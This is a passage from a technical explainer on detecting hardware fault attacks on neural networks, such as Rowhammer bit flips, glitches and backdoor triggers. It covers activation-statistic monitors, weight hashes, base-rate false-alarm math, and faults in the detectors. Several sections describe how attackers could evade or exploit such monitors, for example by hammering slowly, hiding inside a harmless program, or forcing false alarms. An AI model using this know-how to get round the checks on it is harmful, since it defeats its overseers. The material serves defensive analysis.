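A larger uncertainty is that nobody has tested detection on the proposed chip. The developers measured accuracy on a graphics card, with software imitating the counters and the full PULSE classifier analysing the results. The chip would contain a simplified version, a neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, and the paper doesn't report that version's accuracy. The paper also lists the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is, among the most informative measurements. Calculating the loss normally requires the correct answer, which a car on the road doesn't have.

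Only the size and power estimates come from chip synthesis, in which design software turns a circuit description into standard components. The developers synthesised the monitor, but for the accelerator around it they scaled published measurements of Eyeriss, an older research chip. On this basis, BARE-AI adds less than 4% to the chip's area and less than 3% to its energy use, but makes the network about 10% slower. With only 20 counters, the slowdown falls to 6.3%, and detection accuracy is 93.6%.

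BARE-AI's overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, whereas error-correcting codes need more extra bits to correct more errors. But these codes restore the exact original data, and BARE-AI can't. Instead, it resets any weight in a damaged layer that is unusually far from the layer's average. After 20 harmful flips, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to the original 75.3%. It helped the language model Llama-3.2-1B much less, raising accuracy from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack.

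Sign flips show why this kind of repair is limited. If a layer's weights average zero, a weight that changes from 0.4 to −0.4 is as far from the average as before, so a filter that resets it would have reset the correct weight too. After 100 sign flips in large weights of ResNet-18, the repair raised accuracy from 29.3% to 46.9%, about half the original 93.1%. Another table in the paper gives 94.1% recovery for what appears to be the same attack, which is higher than the intact model's accuracy. If a clean copy of the weights is available, reloading it would be a better response to an alarm.

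### One wrong activation among 1,536

BARE-AI's tests involved flipped weights, which affect every picture and often many activations. A fault in the arithmetic, like the one that triggers LATCH, may change a single activation for a single picture. Suppose a layer has 1,536 activations stored as 8-bit integers, and a fault changes one of them from 0 to 127. The layer's mean changes by

$$\frac{127}{1{,}536} \approx 0.08$$

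If the mean is normally 20 and the standard deviation of the activations is 10, chance alone would make the mean vary by about $10/\sqrt{1{,}536} \approx 0.26$ from picture to picture, even if all pictures were of the same kind. The fault shifts the mean by only a third of that. The mean varies much more across real pictures, so a monitor that checks only the mean would miss the fault.

Statistics that respond strongly to extreme values might catch it. Kurtosis is

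$$K = \frac{\text{average of } (a-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

where $a$ is an activation, $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. For a bell curve, $K$ is 3. The wrong value lies 10.7 standard deviations above the mean, and raising this to the fourth power gives about 13,100. Even averaged over 1,536 activations, that is enough to raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 10. The largest activation in the layer also jumps from a little over 50 to 127. The energy rises by only 2%, which would probably go unnoticed.

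Real activations rarely follow a bell curve. Many are zero and a few are very large, so kurtosis may be high in normal operation too. Developers often scale 8-bit activations so that the largest expected value becomes 127. A more precise monitor could store the normal range of every activation, but this takes much more memory than storing a few statistics per layer.

None of these statistics helps if the wrong value is an ordinary one. In one LATCH test, the fault replaced a 73 with a 0. In this layer, that would lower the mean by 0.05 and add one zero to a list that may already contain hundreds. A monitor would be more likely to detect the attack in the later layers, where the backdoor has to raise the score of the attacker's chosen class. No one has published a test of BARE-AI, EMShepherd or AdvScan against LATCH.

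### Checking the weights directly

A device can look for flipped bits by checking its weights directly instead of inferring the damage from activations. Yan and colleagues describe several methods. RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for every group. HASHTAG stores a hash of the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. Both recalculate these values while the device is in use and compare them with the originals.

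A checksum is quick to compute, but some changes cancel out. For example, a simple checksum for a group with the weights 20, −5 and 7 is their sum, 22. Flipping the top bit of 20 gives −108, and the sum falls to −106, which reveals the change. But if the attacker also flips the top bit of −5, that weight becomes 123 and the sum is 22 again. A good hash makes such combinations much harder to find, but takes more computation.

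NeuroPots creates a few decoy "honey neurons" whose weights look especially attractive to an attacker searching for bits that would do harm if changed. The device checks these weights with a checksum and, if they change, restores them from a clean copy in a trusted execution environment. This avoids checking the whole model, but it works only if the attacker targets the honey neurons. Yan and colleagues report that NeuroPots makes a network on a small image dataset 9.7% slower and lowers its accuracy by about 1.4%.

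A check's coverage matters as much as its method. A hash that leaves out biases and normalization weights would miss CoarseHammer, and a device that checks only weights would miss FrameFlip, which alters program code.

A repeated hash check detects a changed weight only after a delay. If a device checks its weights once a second and its camera takes 30 pictures a second, up to 30 answers may depend on the changed weight before the check detects it. Activation statistics are less precise, but a monitor can calculate them for every picture.

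Hashes don't detect a momentary fault in the arithmetic. Suppose a stored weight is 3, an activation is 5, and a glitch makes the chip compute 0 instead of 15. The stored weight is still 3, so its hash doesn't change. The same problem arises if a laser corrupts a weight while a microcontroller reads it from flash memory. The stored copy is still correct, so the program normally gets the right value when it reads the weight again to calculate the hash.

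Yan and colleagues also mention DeepDyve, which uses a second, smaller network to check the main network's answers. This check adds 9.1% to the computation on the same small image dataset. In principle, it can catch a flipped weight as well as a momentary fault, but not a false picture.

### Detecting Rowhammer before it flips a bit

A monitor can also look for the attack that flips the bits. Yan and colleagues list several Rowhammer defences that analyse performance counters or look for suspicious features in a program. Such detectors work because hammering requires very frequent reads from main memory. To activate a row 10,000 times within the 64 milliseconds between refreshes, a program has to sustain about 156,000 activations a second. Ordinary programs rarely do this, because the processor keeps frequently used data in its cache.

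The total number of cache misses is a poor warning sign on a server that runs AI models, because normal use also causes many misses. A language model with 3.2 billion 8-bit weights has to read about 3.2 gigabytes for each token it generates, which makes 50 million cache misses at 64 bytes per read. These reads are spread over roughly 400,000 memory rows, while an attacker concentrates on a few. A useful monitor therefore has to record at least a sample of the addresses a program reads, as well as the number of reads.

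An attacker can try to stay below the alarm threshold by hammering more slowly or adding harmless instructions, but can't slow down indefinitely, because the next refresh restores the charge in the cells. This limit helps defenders less now that memory can be disturbed with fewer activations. Older DDR3 memory required 139,000 activations before the next refresh, or more than two million a second, so attacks were much easier to distinguish from normal use. Counters in the main processor also don't cover a program that hammers a GPU's own memory.

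On a GPU, the memory-error count may be a better signal than execution patterns. In the GPUThor tests with ECC turned on, reported errors far outnumbered silent ones, so an owner who stopped using the card after the first few reports would probably have avoided the silent corruption. The warning is weaker when the memory corrects isolated bit flips inside the chip.

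## How far can an alarm from such a monitor be trusted?

A single alarm usually deserves little trust, because attacks are so rare that even an accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than real ones. Several alarms in a row are better evidence, but waiting for them takes time. An attacker may also damage the monitor or set it off on purpose.

### One real alarm in 10,000

Suppose a monitor checks every inference, meaning every run of the network on one input. It detects 98% of inferences under attack and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones. If an attacker interferes with one inference in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

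$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.98 \times 10^{-6}}{0.98 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 0.0001$$

So about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this, but if the false-alarm rate were cut to one in a million, about half of the alarms would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to break-ins on a small computer network. He assumed a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, it could flag only one in 100,000 of the harmless entries for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false-alarm rate were higher, he expected staff to quickly learn to ignore the alarms.

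How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how often an attacker disturbs the system, as well as on the monitor. If an attacker has a device on a bench and disturbs one inference in a hundred, about half of the monitor's alarms are real.

Many monitors have alarm thresholds that are too low for continuous use. *BARE-AI*'s threshold of two standard deviations, for example, causes a false alarm on about 2.3% of normal inferences if the measurements follow a bell curve. If a model processes 30 camera images a second, or 108,000 an hour, the monitor would raise about 2,500 false alarms an hour. In *BARE-AI*'s tests with one to eight random bit flips, the false-alarm rate was 2.9–4.2%.

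To get one false alarm in a million inferences, or one every nine hours at about 30 inferences per second, the designer would have to raise the threshold from about two standard deviations to about 4.75. The monitor would then miss more attacks. If an attack raises the measurement by four standard deviations on average, the lower threshold detects it 98% of the time, but the higher one only 23%.

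### Waiting for more evidence

Because a flipped weight stays wrong, the monitor can wait for several alarms before the machine reacts. With the 98% and 1% rates from before, and if errors are independent, three pictures in a row all cause false alarms with a probability of

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

The monitor still detects 94% of lasting attacks within the first three pictures ($0.98^3$), but the rule adds a delay of a tenth of a second and would miss a glitch that changes a single answer.

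Weak attacks take longer to detect. Averaging $n$ independent measurements reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If an attack raises each measurement by only half a standard deviation, the monitor has to average about 240 pictures to detect it reliably with one false alarm in a million averages. That takes eight seconds, in which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels more than 130 metres. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains that cumulative-sum alarms have the same trade-off between delay and false alarms.

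In practice, errors are rarely independent, because consecutive pictures show almost the same scene. If glare causes one false alarm, it will probably cause another a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next picture. The probability of three in a row is then $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or one in 400, which is 2,500 times as high as it would be with independent errors.

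Averaging has a similar limit. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of $\rho$, for example because the chip is hot all afternoon, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one measurement. With $\rho = 0.25$, it never falls below half of $\sigma$, however long the monitor waits. A second monitor on the same chip would add little if the same heat affected both.

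### Performance counters as evidence

Researchers have argued for years about whether hardware performance counters are reliable enough for security. Most of the evidence comes from detecting malware on ordinary computers, but a monitor for AI systems would use the same counters.

*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) showed that the counts can be wrong. One test program should have executed 2,000,007 instructions, but the counter recorded 2,000,253. The surplus matched the number of page faults, interruptions in which the operating system makes memory available to a program. An attacker can change the count by causing page faults.

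Other programs add noise too. A processor core switches between programs, and unless the operating system saves the counters at each switch, they mix events from different programs. One malware sample went through 11,735 switches in a minute, and Das and colleagues estimated that this spoiled about 15% of the data recorded for it. When they repeated a published method for detecting one type of software attack, it raised 79 correct alarms and 2,019 false ones. They called counters "too fragile to be used as the sole source of features" for such purposes.

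Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, criticised how researchers had tested malware detectors. Several earlier studies had recorded each program many times and split the recordings at random into training and test data, so the detectors were tested on programs they had already seen. Zhou and colleagues repeated this with 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs, then kept all recordings of a test program out of the training data. The share of malware detected fell from 75% to 22% for a neural network and from 83% to 78% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

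Even the random forest would be impractical on its own. In a test where half the programs were malware, about 16% of the programs it flagged were harmless, which works out to about 15% of all the harmless programs. At that rate, if one program in 1,000 were malicious, only about one alarm in 190 would be real.

Zhou and colleagues also doubted that counters measure what makes a program malicious. Ransomware and privacy software both encrypt files, so the processor does similar work for each, and the difference is who holds the key. A monitor of neural networks has the same problem with a realistic ghost object, because the network does similar work for it as for a real object.

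Botacin and Grégio, in *Why we need a theory of maliciousness*, replied that the answer depends on the attack. In their tests, a detector based on counters was right 96% of the time on malware that exploits side effects in the hardware, such as Rowhammer, and 85% of the time on other malware. A conventional detector that looked at software behaviour was right 6% of the time on the first group and 98% on the second. This supports using counters against some physical attacks, although only about 50 of their 1,000 malware samples exploited the hardware. Botacin and Grégio also pointed out that the critics' datasets were small.

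Commercial products already use counters. According to KAUST's *Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022), Intel's Threat Detection Technology uses them, and Microsoft Defender for Endpoint uses Intel's technology. This shows that companies find counters useful as part of a larger product, but it doesn't show how often an alarm from the counters alone is right.

Later designs try to reduce the noise. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses only counts that should be identical whenever the same code runs, such as completed instructions and branches taken. Das and colleagues found that page faults can make even these counts vary on a desktop processor. A microcontroller that runs one small network should have fewer such interruptions. *R5Detect* (2024) recommends moving averages instead of fixed thresholds, and also advises against relying on counters alone for security.

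Detectors for cache attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from the fast memory they share, have also been poorly tested. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) reviewed 48 papers on such detectors and found that only eight had tested an attacker who tried to hide. The researchers' own detector made no errors on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless programs. It read the counters every 100 milliseconds and needed up to 300 milliseconds to detect an attack. Reading them every 10 milliseconds cut this to 100 milliseconds, but the detector then missed 43% of attacks because each reading contained too little information.

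*Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* (Kosasih, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack hidden inside a modified harmless program. The counter values showed no statistically significant change, and the paper concluded that this kind of detection wasn't ready for real-world use.

A test without false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. Showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per million inferences takes about three million independent trials without one. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces that many in about 28 hours, but consecutive pictures aren't independent, and pictures from a sunny day wouldn't show how the monitor behaves in snow.

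Any change in the workload can cause the same problem. If driving at night raises a network's normal measurements by one standard deviation, the share above a two-standard-deviation threshold rises from 2.3% to 16%, which would mean about 17,000 false alarms an hour. *BARE-AI* remained about 95% accurate when moved to other networks and image collections, but the images came from standard research datasets. A software update that changes the network may also require new reference measurements.

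### Faults in the monitor

A monitor is itself hardware that an attacker can disturb. *Silent Blindness* (Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues, 2026) simulated 453,174 faults in malware detectors that use performance counters. Some faults permanently locked the result of one decision, and others flipped a bit in a stored number.

One detector was a decision tree, which classifies a program through a series of comparisons such as "more than 5,000 cache misses?" It normally found 97.0% of malware, but the worst single fault reduced this to 36.9%. Faults near the top of a tree do the most damage because nearly every program passes through those comparisons. Only 3.9% of the possible faults in this tree reduced detection by five percentage points or more, so an attacker would have to cause one of those few.

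About half of the faults changed neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. An operator who watched only those rates wouldn't notice these faults.

Protecting the whole detector may be unnecessary. The tree had 115 units, each of which compared a value with a stored threshold. Zeraatkar and colleagues calculated that protecting the 16 most critical units would reduce the worst loss from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points and would add circuitry equal to about 35% of the detector's area. Another option is to combine ten detectors in an equally weighted vote. In the 17 comparisons with four counters, no simulated single fault caused a loss of five percentage points or more under this arrangement, but ten detectors need about ten times the silicon.

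Zeraatkar and colleagues used structural simulations, which change parts of a mathematical model of the detector. They didn't disturb a physical chip or simulate its individual logic gates, and their protection figures assume that every protected unit corrects its faults perfectly. The study shows where a detector is fragile but doesn't measure how easily an attacker could cause those faults.

*BARE-AI* argues that its monitor is easy to protect because it is small. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, where Rowhammer can't flip bits as it does in main memory. ECC would add one bit for every eight, a trivial amount at this size. Three copies of the classifier could also vote, which would add less than 4% to the area of even the smallest accelerator the paper considered.

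The argument is convincing for Rowhammer, and *Silent Blindness* supports the claim that a little redundancy can prevent most damage from a single fault. The argument is less convincing for a voltage glitch, which could disturb all three copies at once if they share a power supply. ECC protects stored numbers but not the circuits that compute with them. *BARE-AI*'s threat model also excludes an attacker who probes or modifies the chip. The classifier meant for the chip is a small neural network, and this type did badly without redundancy in Zeraatkar and colleagues' simulations. In their version with four counters, 23% of faults caused a serious loss of detection.

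### What a machine can do after an alarm

A response is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is real, $H$ the harm that the response would prevent and $C$ its cost, the condition is

$$p\,H > C$$

When $p$ is one in 10,000, a response is justified only if the harm it could prevent is more than 10,000 times the harm it causes. Repeating a computation in a car easily meets this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not.

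| Response | What it can correct | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the computation | A momentary fault | Disturb every attempt, so that no answer arrives in time |
| Reload the weights | Flipped bits in memory | Keep flipping bits, so that the machine is always reloading |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Faults in the main network or its chip, if the controller doesn't share them | Set off the alarm, then attack the simpler controller |
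| Stop or land | Nothing, but it can limit the harm | Block a road, or make a drone land where the attacker can take it |

Repeating the computation after each of 2,500 false alarms an hour adds only 2.3% to the work. Reloading the weights from storage takes longer. If a network has 100 megabytes of weights and its storage delivers a gigabyte a second, each reload takes a tenth of a second, and 2,500 reloads would stop the machine from answering for about four minutes in every hour. It is better to compare a hash of the weights in memory with the correct value first, and reload only if they differ. Even an imprecise monitor is then useful, because its alarms can trigger this more precise check.

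Repeating the computation or reloading the weights doesn't help against a spoofed sensor. Switching to a simpler controller helps only if that controller uses other sensors. After an alarm about its camera, a drone might navigate by satellite instead, but this would help an attacker who can spoof satellite signals. The simpler controller therefore needs as much protection as the main one, and the machine needs a safe way to switch back.

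Stopping the system is the alarm response that attackers are most tempted to exploit, because triggering an alarm is often easier than causing a particular wrong answer. Erasing a secret key has the same weakness and is harder to undo. A designer can require stronger evidence, such as a failed hash check or disagreement between separate sensors, before the system takes either step.

False alarms can also lead operators to disable or ignore the monitor. Zeraatkar and colleagues include faults that cause so many false alarms that operators may switch the detector off. Axelsson mentions old advice to get around burglar alarms during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. But an attacker who knows how long the machine waits can try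 to finish the attack before it responds.
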